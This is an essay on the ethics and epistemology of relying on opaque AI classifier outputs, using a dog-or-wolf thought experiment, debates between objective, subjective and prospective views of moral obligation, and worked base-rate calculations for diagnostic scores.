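# Responsibility for decisions that rest on an opaque AI output: what is true of the system and what its user can know

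## The facts about a system and what its user can know

Doctors, police officers, judges and benefits officials now make some of their decisions using the output of an artificial intelligence system, such as a percentage beside a diagnosis, a name beside a face, or a risk grade beside a defendant. Often they cannot check how the system arrived at it. When such a decision goes wrong, people easily confuse two questions. The first is whether the output was correct and whether the system usually gets similar cases right. The second is what the person who relied on it knew about the system and the case, and what they could have found out. Philosophers and lawyers care about both questions because a person can make a wrong decision without being at fault, or make the right one only by luck.

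In *AI, decisions, and the reasons to believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina (2025) uses a thought experiment to separate the facts about a system from what its user can know. You are deciding what to do with an animal. If it is a dog, you will take it home to your family as a pet. You cannot see the animal, or even a picture of it. All you have is a program called BCSE ("Best Classification System Ever"), which its sellers advertise as a decision-making assistant. The program receives a photograph of the animal and returns a percentage, such as "85% dog", but you do not know how it arrived at that figure.

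The sellers also report a high success rate, which is accurate for photographs composed like those the developers used to build the program. You don't know that the rate holds only for such photographs, or that every wolf in the developers' photographs had snow behind it. The program separates wolves from dogs by the snow, so it may well label a wolf on a lawn "dog".

Classifiers with this sort of defect exist. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports an experiment with one that researchers deliberately made defective by training it only on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. The defect can also arise unintentionally. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines how an image-recognition network tells Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, and finds that the features that affect the result include grass and the tops of human heads, which have nothing to do with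 a dog's breed.

A classifier is a system that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one of several categories. The number it attaches to a category is called the score. The score comes from the classifier's own calculation, and it can be read as the chance that the category is correct only if someone has compared similar scores with the true categories. Most people would nonetheless read "85% dog" as an 85 per cent chance that the animal is a dog.

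### The animal, the program and the evidence

Whether the animal is a dog or a wolf does not depend on the program's score. The program's reliability is the proportion of photographs of a certain kind that it classifies correctly, and it has that reliability even if nobody has ever measured it. Reliability can vary greatly with the kind of photograph. BCSE may be close to perfect on photographs in which the wolves stand in snow and the dogs do not, but worthless on summer photographs of wolves, so no single figure covers both.

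Your evidence, by contrast, consists of one score, an advertisement and a reported success rate. You can also get evidence about the animal without getting much about the program. If a vet walks out of the back room and tells you that the animal is a dog, you have excellent evidence about the animal but have learned almost nothing about BCSE.

Epistemologists distinguish between a system's reliability and a person's grounds for trusting it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) apply this distinction to computer systems in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. A belief has external justification if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if no one knows that it does. It has internal justification if the believer can give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They point out that real users can never take the external standpoint and must judge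 a system by the reasons available to them. A police officer steering a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory, for example, cannot check whether its object recognition is reliable except by using her own evidence.

Schmidt and Blatt distinguish how often a computer is right from how often a person relying on it ends up right. Suppose the robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may take it as beyond doubt that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be warier. The same output leaves only the second person with well-formed beliefs. "Reliability" here means how often the system is right. As Schmidt and Blatt point out, a reliable system can still yield a great many false beliefs if the person using it misreads it.

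Whether the output was true is separate from whether the user had good grounds for relying on it, so there are four combinations. The classifier's output is "dog" in each of these examples.

| | Good grounds for relying on the output | Poor grounds for relying on the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output true** | Shelter staff have tested the classifier on hundreds of photographs from their own yard, with dogs and wolves both on snow and on grass, and found very few errors. The animal is a dog. | The adopter has read only the advertisement. The photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and the output is "dog" because there is no snow. |
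| **Output false** | The same staff rely on the same test results. This animal is a wolf, and one of the rare errors. | The adopter has read only the advertisement. The photograph shows a wolf on a lawn, and the output is "dog" because there is no snow. |

The adopter who has read only the advertisement has the same information, reasons in the same way and does the same thing whether the animal is a dog or a wolf. The difference in outcome is due entirely to the animal. The same goes for the shelter staff, who checked carefully in both cases and were unlucky in one. Anybody who judges these people purely by the outcome will praise the careless adopter when the animal is a dog and condemn the careful staff when it is a wolf.

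The table leaves out one possibility, that a user has good grounds for trusting a bad system. If the sellers had faked a convincing set of independent test results, a sensible adopter might have had good reason to trust BCSE, though it would have been as hopeless as before. Good grounds are those it is reasonable to act on given the evidence the user has, but they don't guarantee that the system deserves trust.

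Babushkina would move almost everyone who relies on a classifier alone into the right-hand column. She argues that a belief based on such an output is not knowledge, because when it is correct this is "largely due to epistemic luck". She compares relying on the output to asking a random person in the street or flipping a coin, which gives you some reason to believe something but no guarantee. She concludes that nobody should use such a system for decisions without another way to check the truth.

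This seems right for BCSE and for someone who knows nothing about it beyond the sales pitch, but it looks too strong as a claim about classifiers in general. X-rays and vets' opinions come with no guarantee either, and people reasonably act on both. A classifier with a known error rate on the right sort of photograph differs from a coin in how often it is right, which is the difference that matters. The thought experiment does establish that the user needs some idea of that rate, and that a seller's unqualified claim of a "high success rate" doesn't provide it.

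### Two meanings of "ontological condition"

Babushkina describes part of her project as shifting attention from the ontological to the epistemic conditions of responsibility. The epistemic condition is what a person must know, believe or be able to find out to be responsible for a decision. She uses "ontological condition" in two senses.

In her survey of the existing literature, Babushkina uses "ontological conditions" to mean the properties that someone needs in order to be responsible for anything at all. Examples include being able to account for one's actions and being a suitable target for reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Debates about whether a machine could ever be to blame concern these conditions, because they depend on whether machines have sentience, empathy or intentions. Later in the paper, the phrase refers instead to the "hard fact" that the adopted animal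 is a dog. Unless it is one, she says, adopting it was not the right choice.

She wants philosophers to spend less time on the question of which beings can be responsible. She is not saying, as a reader might think, that facts matter less than people suppose and beliefs matter more. In the case of the animal, she holds that the facts are fixed, the belief can change, and it is the decision-maker's job to bring the belief into line with the facts.

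From here on, "ontological condition" has the down-to-earth meaning: what must in fact be so, about the case or the system, for the decision to be right, whatever anyone believes. Which of the two it concerns depends on the decision. For the adopter it concerns the animal, since a dog makes a perfectly good pet even if a worthless program picked it out. For a shelter manager who is thinking of buying BCSE to sort every new arrival, it concerns the program, and how often it is right on the photographs that this shelter takes. (Some philosophers deny that the rightness of a decision depends on such facts at all, and tie it to the evidence instead. Babushkina sides with the facts.)

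### Opacity and what a user could find out

People usually explain the adopter's predicament by calling the program a black box. The philosophical term is opacity, and its standard definition comes from work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". He calls it essentially opaque to that person if the person's nature makes knowing all of them impossible. On this account, a process is always opaque to a particular person. A program can be opaque to its user and less so to its programmer, and it can stop being opaque to the user once they learn more.

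The definition is very demanding. Humphreys holds that no human can examine and justify every step of the computation behind a simulation, and the same is plainly true of a large neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image classifiers. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. If we divide the computation into a few big stages, a scientist can know something about each, so the simulation isn't opaque. But if the elements are single additions, it is hard to believe that all of them are relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

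Beisbart's version has an advantage for questions of responsibility because difficulty comes in degrees, and so does what we can fairly expect a person to overcome. But he mostly considers how opaque a method is to human beings in general, and judging a particular adopter or doctor requires knowing how hard the method was for that person to understand. It makes sense to combine Beisbart's idea that opacity comes in degrees with Humphreys's reference to a person and a time. In the sense that matters for the adopter, a system is opaque if its user cannot trace how an input led to the output, whether the obstacle is technical or commercial.

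Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who knows, or could know, how a system reached its output. In shallow opacity, the person affected doesn't know, but the institution behind the system could find out. For example, a bank that rejects a credit application by saying "the system has decided" may be able to say more. In standard opacity, the experts don't know either. This is common in machine learning, where developers may be unable to explain the patterns a program extracts from data. In deep opacity, even the experts could not possibly know how the system reached its output.

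These differences affect how someone can defend their decision afterwards. They could say "I couldn't see how it worked" in all of Müller's cases, but a phone call or a contract clause might have ended shallow opacity, while no amount of diligence would have ended deep opacity.

The adopter needs to know that BCSE goes by the snow, and they can find that out without understanding most of its calculations. Opacity therefore explains only part of their failure to know it. The experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* gives some idea of how hard it is to find out. The researchers recruited 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They showed them ten photographs with the spoiled classifier's outputs, which were wrong for a wolf with no snow behind it and a husky with snow behind it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12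 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them the same photographs with an explanation of each output, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

Nearly half of the students suspected the truth from ten pictures and two errors, without seeing inside the classifier. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, as the researchers say. The students were also trained and had been told to think about how the classifier worked, whereas Babushkina's adopter has no training and no pictures.

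For any user, it helps to separate what they know, what they could find out and what they cannot know. The adopter knows the score, the advertisement and the reported success rate. They also know that they have no idea how the program works, which is more useful than it sounds. What they could find out depends on whom they can ask. The sellers could tell them which photographs the success rate came from, and whoever took this animal's picture could tell them whether there was snow in it. If BCSE is a large neural network, nobody, including the adopter, can follow every calculation it makes.

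In Babushkina's telling of the thought experiment, the score is the only information you have about the animal, so most of these routes are closed. In real life, they are rarely all closed at once. Even when they are, the adopter can still notice that they haven't found out whether the program is reliable. Babushkina says the adopter can either hold off and look for other confirmation that the animal is a dog, or go ahead knowing they are taking a chance.

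### Responsibility before and after the act

Philosophers have long held that responsibility for an action has two conditions, which Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces to Aristotle. The person must have acted with enough freedom and influence over what happened (the control condition) and must have known what they were doing (the epistemic condition). Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using, an item that Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected. His example is a judge who relies on a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, without knowing how the system arrived at it. He says there is a sense in which she does not know what she is doing. He assumes that only humans can meet the two conditions, because AI systems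 have neither free will nor awareness. *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis* reaches a related conclusion about medicine, that if an AI system is merely a tool, its failures are not its own mistakes and nobody is justified in attributing the error to it.

The adopter therefore can't shift moral responsibility for the wolf to BCSE. The control condition gives the adopter little excuse either, since nobody is forcing them to take the animal, and Babushkina remarks that relying on AI is not like having a gun to one's head. Whether the adopter is responsible thus depends mostly on the epistemic condition.

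Questions about responsibility can be asked before or after harm occurs. Babushkina thinks that most writing on AI and responsibility starts after the harm. If an adopted wolf has bitten a child, for example, the question is who should take the blame, or what might excuse them. She calls this outlook imputability because it concerns imputing a wrong to a person. The forward-looking alternative is mitigation, which starts while the harm is still only a possibility. Here the adopter asks how to make sure they don't bring a wolf home. Coeckelbergh similarly distinguishes backward-looking responsibility for an accident from forward-looking responsibility for preventing one.

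She objects that the blame-centred outlook is compatible with doing nothing. A person can be entirely ready to pay the hospital bills, apologise and live with the guilt, and still adopt the animal on a whim. A decision, unlike an action, can still change in response to new evidence. She wants to locate the user's responsibility in the decision because that is where the classifier's output enters.

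This is why the user's knowledge is central. After the child has been bitten, the question is whether the adopter knew enough to be held to account, and not having known about the snow may count in their favour. Before the adoption, that ignorance can't help them, and the question is what they need to know to choose rightly. Since BCSE is their only source, this means asking what they would have to know about how it produces its outputs before "85% dog" could be a good reason to adopt. Babushkina derives from this an obligation to evaluate one's reasons before acting on them.

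Babushkina slightly overstates the contrast. People who expect blame have a motive to check, and giving them that motive is much of the point of blame. Those who judge afterwards also consider what the person did beforehand to check, as well as the harm. Babushkina concedes something close to this when she says nobody can properly account for an action unless they weighed their reasons for it at the time.

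But even conscientious judging cannot remove one difference between the two standpoints. After the bite, investigators know what to look for. They can pull up the photograph, see the lawn, run a few more pictures through the program and discover in an afternoon that it was responding to snow. This shows that people with the photographs, the program and a reason to be suspicious could discover the defect. The adopter had one number and an advertisement, and any judgment about what they could have found out has to start from those.

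## Choosing the standard: facts, beliefs or evidence

The investigators who see the lawn in the photograph can say that the adopter made the wrong choice, because the animal was a wolf. The adopter can answer that the choice was right given what the sellers had said. Who is correct depends on whether we should judge a choice by the facts, the chooser's beliefs or the chooser's evidence.

Moral philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether what a person morally ought to do, all things considered, depends on the facts, the person's beliefs or the person's evidence. Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), sorts their answers into three views, one for each standard.

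On the objective view, a person ought to do something if and only if it is in fact the best option they have. G. E. Moore held this view, and Babushkina takes the same side.

On the subjective view, a person ought to do something if and only if they believe it is their best option. H. A. Prichard defended this view in the 1930s and converted W. D. Ross, who had until then accepted the objective view.

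On the prospective view, which is Zimmerman's own, a person ought to do something if and only if it is the best bet given their evidence. This usually means the option with the highest expected value. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability on the evidence, and add up the results. (Zimmerman speaks of "expectable" value, because he also allows for doubt about how much an outcome matters.)

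In all of these definitions, "best" can mean having the best consequences, showing the most respect for people's rights, or showing the most compassion.

The three views usually agree, since people's beliefs tend to fit their evidence and their evidence tends to fit the facts. But all three can differ. To adapt an example of Zimmerman's, suppose a doctor can treat a rash with a cream, tablets or an injection. The cream would in fact work best, she believes the tablets would, and her evidence favours the injection. She ought to prescribe the cream on the objective view, the tablets on the subjective view and the injection on the prospective view.

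One of Ross's arguments for moving from the objective view to a belief-based one was that doing what is in fact best can be unreasonable. In Zimmerman's example, a doctor who throws a cloth over three drugs and picks one at random acts unreasonably even if she happens to pick the right one. Ross thought that doing what you believe to be best is always reasonable. Zimmerman replies that this is at most an argument against the objective view, since it shows that luck isn't enough for acting rightly but not that sincere belief is enough.

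### Jackson's drug case

Much of the recent debate concerns a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, developing an earlier one by Donald Regan. In Zimmerman's version, Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint that will become permanent if she doesn't treat it. Drug B would cure him partially. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell from her evidence which is which. Drug A is in fact the cure.

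Suppose a complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −1,000.

| Option | Possible outcomes on Jill's evidence | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure, 50% death | −475 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure for certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure, 50% death | −475 | −1,000 |
| No drug | Permanent illness for certain | 0 | 0 |

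The expected value of drug A is half of 50 plus half of −1,000, or −475. Holly Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, gives Zimmerman's own figure for death as only −100, which makes the expected value of each risky drug −25. Drug B has a higher expected value in both cases. With death at −1,000, Jill would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that drug A was the cure for it to have a higher expected value than drug B.

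Drug B cannot be the best option, because one of the other drugs is certain to be better. A rule of doing whatever is probably best would therefore exclude the drug that almost everyone thinks Jill should give. Zimmerman starts with that rule as a rough statement of the prospective view, and this case shows why he has to replace it with one based on expected value.

The same problem can arise with opaque systems. Suppose a doctor needs to choose an antibiotic for a patient. Her hospital has two classifiers, both opaque to her, that each pick a drug based on the patient's record. She knows from a safety notice that one is accurate and the other will pick a drug that kills patients like hers, but she doesn't know which is which. If she runs both, she gets two different drugs and can't tell which is safe. Her only other option is to send a sample to the laboratory, which will identify the right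 drug in two days, but the patient will stay ill until then.

If a quick cure is worth 50, a cure after two days 40 and death −1,000, the calculation is the same as in Jill's case. Following either classifier has an expected value of −475, and the laboratory test has a value of 40. Suppose the classifier on the left is accurate. On the objective view, the doctor ought to follow it. She doesn't know it is accurate, but she does know that the test is not the best option, because one of the classifiers would get the patient the right drug two days sooner. Yet it seems clear that she ought to send the sample to the laboratory.

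The argument depends on there being two classifiers. If there were only one, and it might be accurate or faulty, the test might be the best option. A defender of the objective view could then say that the doctor doesn't know what she ought to do and is sensibly being cautious. With two classifiers, she sends the sample knowing that a better option was available. Real users more often have one system that may or may not be any good, so real cases challenge the objective view less than the thought experiment does.

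### The dispute between Zimmerman and Graham

Zimmerman thinks that Jill's case refutes the objective view. He starts from the claim that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong, all things considered. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug B. But if she accepted the objective view, she would believe that giving drug B was wrong, because she knows that one of the other drugs is better.

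One response is that "ought" has two senses, so Jill objectively ought to give drug A and subjectively ought to give drug B. Zimmerman imagines a doctor who gets this kind of answer and complains that she still doesn't know which "ought" to act on. He thinks her complaint is fair, and that a conscientious person cares about only one of the senses.

Peter Graham, who defends the objective view, agrees with Zimmerman about that, and also agrees that a conscientious Jill would give drug B. According to Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, Graham replies that some wrongs are much graver than others. Failing to cure John completely is a minor wrong, while killing him is a terrible one. Jill therefore accepts the certainty of a minor wrong to avoid an even chance of the terrible one. The doctor with two classifiers can reason the same way when she sends off the sample.

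In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), Graham argues that objective theories are also more useful under uncertainty than their critics suppose. Someone who cares only about his own well-being, and thinks that well-being consists of pleasure, can estimate how much pleasure each outcome would bring, weight that amount by the outcome's likelihood and choose accordingly. His theory of well-being isn't about his evidence, but he can still use the theory to decide. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person couldn't do the same with an objective theory of right and wrong.

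Smith has an independent objection to Zimmerman's claim about conscientious people. Zimmerman allows that such a person may risk doing wrong. Suppose Jill's reading in moral philosophy makes it 99.98 per cent likely that the objective view is true. She should still give drug B, although she is almost certain that doing so is wrong, and the same holds at any higher probability short of certainty. It is hard to see why a conscientious person could do this when almost certain but never when fully certain.

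These replies refute Zimmerman's argument. Conscientious people avoid what they believe is wrong because they can usually identify an option that isn't wrong. When they can't, choosing a small, certain wrong may be better than risking somebody's life.

Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, also points out that the argument works only against theories on which an option can fall between the best and the worst. Suppose an act is right because it conforms to a rule, such as never gambling with a patient's life to cure a rash. An act either conforms or it doesn't, and giving drug B does. Someone who holds this theory can accept the objective view, as Zimmerman defines it, and still say that Jill ought to give drug B.

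Graham's position has its own weakness, though, in how it interprets the sentence "Jill ought to give drug B". He can't treat this as a moral "ought", because on his view giving drug B is morally wrong. He first called it a pragmatic "ought", which concerns the best means to whatever goals a person has. Smith objects that a doctor with no interest in morality still morally ought to give drug B. In later work Graham ties the "ought" to the goals that Jill ideally should have, those of a conscientious person. Smith answers that this ideal is a moral one, so the "ought" is moral too. She seems to be right, because a doctor who follows whichever classifier is nearer, only wanting to finish her shift early, has failed morally as well as reasoned badly about means and ends.

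The prospective view also has trouble with cases like Jill's. Smith describes a doctor, Harry, who can do nothing about a patient's tremor or prescribe treatment F or G. Any of the three options might end with the tremor gone. At worst, the patient could lose the use of a foot if Harry does nothing, or the use of a hand if he prescribes F or G. Smith values these worst outcomes at −30 for doing nothing, −110 for F and −160 for G. Harry has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Harry therefore knows that doing nothing is wrong on the prospective view, but Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we would then have to abandon the prospective view for a rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Smith thinks this is absurd and that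 the form of argument is at fault.

Mason (2013) replies in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* by distinguishing two versions of the prospective view. If rightness depends on Harry's own beliefs, his colleague's remark changes nothing, because he still can't tell whether F or G is better. She concedes that a case of this kind can be made to work if rightness depends instead on what a reasonable person would believe. But she adds that defenders of the prospective view can then keep to their position, as defenders of the objective view do in Jill's case.

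People can be unsure what their evidence supports because they doubt their own arithmetic. In an example from Littlejohn's *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, drug B would make a patient feel much better (a value of 40). A statistics professor has two other drugs, one that cures quickly (80) and one that kills slowly (−200). He will tell you truthfully which is the cure if you solve a probability problem correctly, but if you get it wrong, he will flip a mental coin to decide whether to tell the truth. You answer 75 per cent, and he names drug A. Your answer is correct, so your evidence settles that drug A is the cure. But unless you are at least 71 per cent sure of your answer, drug B looks like the better choice. A user who has all the figures about a classifier but doubts that she has combined them properly is in much the same position.

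Zimmerman (2006) accepted that there may be no very helpful answer to the question of what to do when you don't know what you ought to do. Smith offers one by giving a moral theory two levels. The upper level says which acts are in fact right, and the lower level contains guides for people who can't tell which acts those are. "Maximise expected value" is one such guide, but the theory must also include simpler ones for people in Harry's position. Jill might still complain that this gives her two answers, but she can only follow the lower-level one. She would gladly follow the upper-level answer, "Give whichever drug cures him", if she knew which drug that was.

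So the drug case supports the conclusion that what a person morally ought to choose, when they have to choose, depends on their evidence. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that the facts are the wrong standard for every purpose.

### Advice from someone who knows more

Suppose Jill asks her colleague Jack what she ought to do, and Jack knows that drug A is the cure. If he replies, "You ought to give him drug A", his answer seems true as well as helpful. On the prospective view it looks false, because Jill's evidence when she asks still favours drug B.

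Zimmerman at first accepted that Jack's answer would be false but said that Jack could still be justified in giving it, because it would lead to a better result. This is hard to believe, because Jill would take the answer as correct, not as a well-meant lie. Mason suggests that Jack means that the evidence from his point of view favours drug A. Jill would naturally ask what that evidence was, and once he told her, she would be in the same position as he is. But Kiesewetter thinks that on readings of this kind Jack doesn't answer Jill's question, since she asked what she ought to do and he told her how things look to him.

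Zimmerman later proposed that Jill is asking what she would be obliged to do when the time comes if both she and Jack did everything they ought to do until then. Kiesewetter replies with a case in which Jack knows which drug is the cure but just shrugs when Jill asks. If Jack had done what he ought to, Jill would have learned which drug it was, so on Zimmerman's reading she can be sure that "drug B" is the wrong answer to her question. But Jack won't help and she has no other source of information, so she ought to give drug B.

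Kiesewetter's own solution is that what you ought to do now depends on the evidence you have now, while what you ought to do later depends on the evidence you would have by then if, in the meantime, you did everything you had decisive reason to do. If Jill still has time to ask Jack, and he will tell her what he knows, it is already true that she ought to give drug A. If he won't tell her, she ought to give drug B.

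The doctor with two classifiers may have a Jack of her own, perhaps an engineer who wrote the safety notice and knows which classifier it was about. If she can reach him by telephone before she has to decide, she ought to follow the classifier on the left, even though nothing she knows yet favours it. If he is on holiday and nobody else knows, she ought to send the sample. (How much trouble she should take to find him is a further question.)

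This solution fits most cases, but it assumes that the adviser will manage to pass on the information. Littlejohn imagines an adviser who knows that the doctor will ignore her because there are too many bad advisers. If she says "You should give drug A", her statement still seems true. People sometimes use "ought" for what would in fact be best, whatever evidence the listener has.

### Ways of misusing each standard

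People who apply the objective view carelessly judge in hindsight, concluding from a bad result that the person was at fault. Its defenders are usually careful to avoid this. In Graham's example, Chen flips a light switch to help someone look for her wallet, with no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Graham thinks that Chen acts wrongly but is blameless, and would even have been to blame for refusing to help.

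Hindsight can also make a reckless decision look good. If a hundred doctors each face the choice between two classifiers and guess, about fifty will cure their patients at once. Each of those fifty gets a result worth 50, which beats the 40 that a cautious colleague gets by waiting for the laboratory. The rest will kill their patients. The hundred guesses total about −47,500, compared with 4,000 for a hundred laboratory tests. A hospital that looked only at the successful half would wrongly conclude that guessing is better than testing.

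Judging a past decision by facts learned later can still be useful. Mason imagines Jill discovering that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, and saying that she now sees what the right thing would have been. It makes sense for her to say this if she wants to do better next time.

The subjective view risks excusing sincere overconfidence. Suppose the doctor is convinced that the classifier on the right is accurate because it worked for her last week. On the subjective view she ought to follow it, and she will have done what she ought even if the patient dies. Mason lists objections from Zimmerman, including that people could discover all their duties by introspection and that someone with no beliefs about what is best would have no duties. A user who had never wondered whether a classifier worked would therefore bear very little responsibility. Mason adds that the view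 doesn't help people who are unsure, since it tells them to do what they think is right when they don't know what to think.

The prospective view avoids both of these faults, but whoever applies it must decide what counts as the evidence. Suppose there is only one classifier, and the outcomes have the same values as before. If the evidence is the sellers' claim that the classifier is right 99.5 per cent of the time, following it has an expected value of 44.75, which is higher than the laboratory's 40. If the evidence is instead the ward's own records, which show 95 per cent accuracy for patients like this one, the expected value falls to −2.5. A doctor in a hurry can therefore justify following the classifier by choosing to believe the sellers' figure.

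Mason's version of the view offers some protection because it goes by what a reasonable person in the doctor's position would believe. Such a person is good enough at judging probabilities, though not a perfect reasoner, and would presumably trust the ward's records over a sales claim. By contrast, Zimmerman now counts only the evidence a person has actually used, a change he made partly in response to Harry's case. His view is therefore more lenient towards a doctor who has the records on her desk but never looks at them.

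Even on Mason's version, people can arrange to have little evidence. A hospital that never tests its classifiers will have few results that count against them. And if the doctor never opened the safety notice, following a classifier may have been the best choice given what she knew at the time. Any fault would then lie in her not having opened the notice.

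## Working out what a score says about the case in hand

A doctor who wants to act on her evidence has to know what it supports. Suppose she runs a chest X-ray through an opaque classifier and gets "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis". Babushkina and Votsis (2022), in *Epistemo-ethical constraints on AI-human decision making for diagnostic purposes*, use this example to break down the reasoning that many people would find natural:

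1. The output is "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis".
2. So the patient most likely has pneumonia.
3. So the patient has pneumonia.
4. So the doctor should treat the patient for pneumonia.

Only the first line comes from the classifier. The doctor adds the others herself, perhaps without noticing, and in each she assumes something that isn't in the output.

### From the output to "most likely"

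Babushkina and Votsis reject two readings of "most likely". The first is that this case fits the concept of pneumonia better than it fits the other two concepts. The second is that 85 out of 100 cases like this one turn out to be pneumonia.

Against the first, they argue that the network only deals with images and labels. During training, it adjusts its calculations until they sort a set of X-rays under the labels people gave them. It uses every part of each image, including the background. This always produces some pattern, whether or not that pattern relates to diseased lungs. The score measures how closely a new X-ray fits the pattern for the images labelled "pneumonia".

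They object to the second because nobody chose the training images to reflect how often each disease occurs, so the network could not learn those frequencies. The categories also need not exclude each other, since a patient can have pneumonia and cancer at once. And if the classifier has only these three labels, it will divide 100 per cent among them even when the patient is healthy.

Babushkina and Votsis suggest treating the percentages as degrees of possibility, an idea from Lotfi Zadeh, who developed the theory of categories with blurred edges. In Zadeh's example, it is entirely possible for Hans to eat three eggs for breakfast (possibility 1) but not very probable that he will (probability 0.1). Likewise, "85% pneumonia" would measure how easily the label can be applied to the X-ray, not how probable the disease is.

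Babushkina and Votsis are right that the score isn't a probability as it stands. But a degree of possibility is not much use to a doctor choosing a treatment, and a hospital can get a probability from the score by checking its records to see what past patients with that score turned out to have. Babushkina and Votsis say that the step to "most likely" needs proof from an independent source, and such records are an independent source.

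Some systems make the step hard to see. According to Babushkina and Votsis, users of CheXpert, an X-ray system, see outputs such as "pleural effusion (very likely)". This gives a doctor the second line of the argument, and the doctor may not realise that somebody had to infer it.

### How common the disease is

Suppose the hospital treats any pneumonia score above a certain level as a positive result, and has checked its classifier's results against later, confirmed diagnoses. The classifier gives a positive result for 90 per cent of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 95 per cent of patients who don't (its specificity).

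How often a positive result from such a classifier is right depends on the base rate, which is how common pneumonia is among the patients examined. Where pneumonia is rare, a positive result may be right less often than the nine times out of ten that most people would expect at a minimum. The table compares 100,000 people in a screening programme, of whom 1 in 1,000 has pneumonia, with 100,000 patients at a chest clinic, of whom 30 per cent do.

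| | Screening programme | Chest clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with pneumonia | 100 | 30,000 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 27,000 |
| False positive results | 4,995 | 3,500 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 1.8% | 88.5% |

In the screening programme, the false positives come from 99,900 people without pneumonia. Even a 5 per cent error rate among so many people produces far more positive results than the 100 people who are ill. The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

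Probability of pneumonia given a positive result = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Odds are often easier to use. A positive result is 18 times as common among people with pneumonia as among people without it (90 per cent against 5 per cent), so it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 18. In the screening programme, the odds rise from 1:999 to 18:999, so pneumonia is still very unlikely. In the clinic, they rise from 3:7 to 54:7. A positive result makes pneumonia more likely than not only if the base rate is above about 5.3 per cent.

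Overall accuracy does not measure how likely a positive result is to be correct. The classifier is right about 95 per cent of people in the screening programme and 93.5 per cent in the clinic, so its accuracy is slightly higher in the screening programme, even though almost all of its positive results there are wrong.

The same problem affects a score that somebody has carefully checked. Suppose the clinic finds that 85 per cent of its patients with a score of "85% pneumonia" do have pneumonia. At the clinic, the doctor can take the score at face value. If she then moves to the screening programme and the classifier responds to sick and healthy people just as before, the same score means a probability of about 1.3 per cent. (In practice its responses might change too, since people who turn up for screening tend to have milder disease.)

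She can do these calculations without seeing inside the classifier. She needs its error rates and a rough idea of how many of her patients have pneumonia, and a hospital can find out both.

### From "most likely" to a treatment

Even at the clinic, more than one positive result in ten is wrong. Babushkina and Votsis call the step from "most likely" to "it is pneumonia" a leap of faith. They also think the earlier step, from the output to "most likely", is unjustified, so treating the patient on the output alone would be right only by accident.

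The doctor can often choose a treatment without first concluding which disease the patient has. Suppose that 85, 10 and 5 per cent really are the probabilities of the three diseases, and that the patient has exactly one of them. Antibiotics are worth 50 to a patient with pneumonia, while a patient with cancer or tuberculosis loses 400 if the right treatment comes late. Giving antibiotics and sending the patient home has an expected value of 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 400, or −17.5. If a further scan reduces the value by 5 but catches the other diseases in time to prevent the loss, antibiotics plus the scan have an expected value of 37.5.

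Although pneumonia is by far the most likely diagnosis, treating the patient only for pneumonia is a bad choice. A doctor who concludes "it is pneumonia" ignores the 15 per cent chance of another diagnosis, which should have made her order the scan. If she writes "pneumonia" in the notes, the next doctor won't know there was any doubt.

### When a good test result hides a shortcut

These calculations assume that the classifier's error rates hold for the patient in front of the doctor. Those rates may not hold if the classifier relies on something that happened to accompany the disease in the test images. The dog-or-wolf program is a severe example of this problem.

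Suppose the program's only rule is to label a photograph "wolf" if it shows snow and "dog" if it doesn't. Its developers test it on 1,000 photographs, half of wolves and half of dogs. Snow appears in 475 of the wolf photographs and 25 of the dog photographs. The program correctly labels the 475 wolves with snow and the 475 dogs without it, so it scores 95 per cent.

An adopter sends in a photograph of an animal indoors. There is no snow, so the system outputs "dog", as it would for any animal indoors. If 30 per cent of the animals in indoor photographs are wolves, the chance that this one is a wolf is 30 per cent both before and after the adopter sees the output.

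In the test, the system output "dog" for 95 per cent of the dogs and 5 per cent of the wolves. An adopter who trusted the test would conclude that this output multiplies the odds of a dog by 19, which would raise the chance of a dog from 70 per cent to about 98 per cent. The arithmetic would be correct, but three in ten of these animals would still be wolves.

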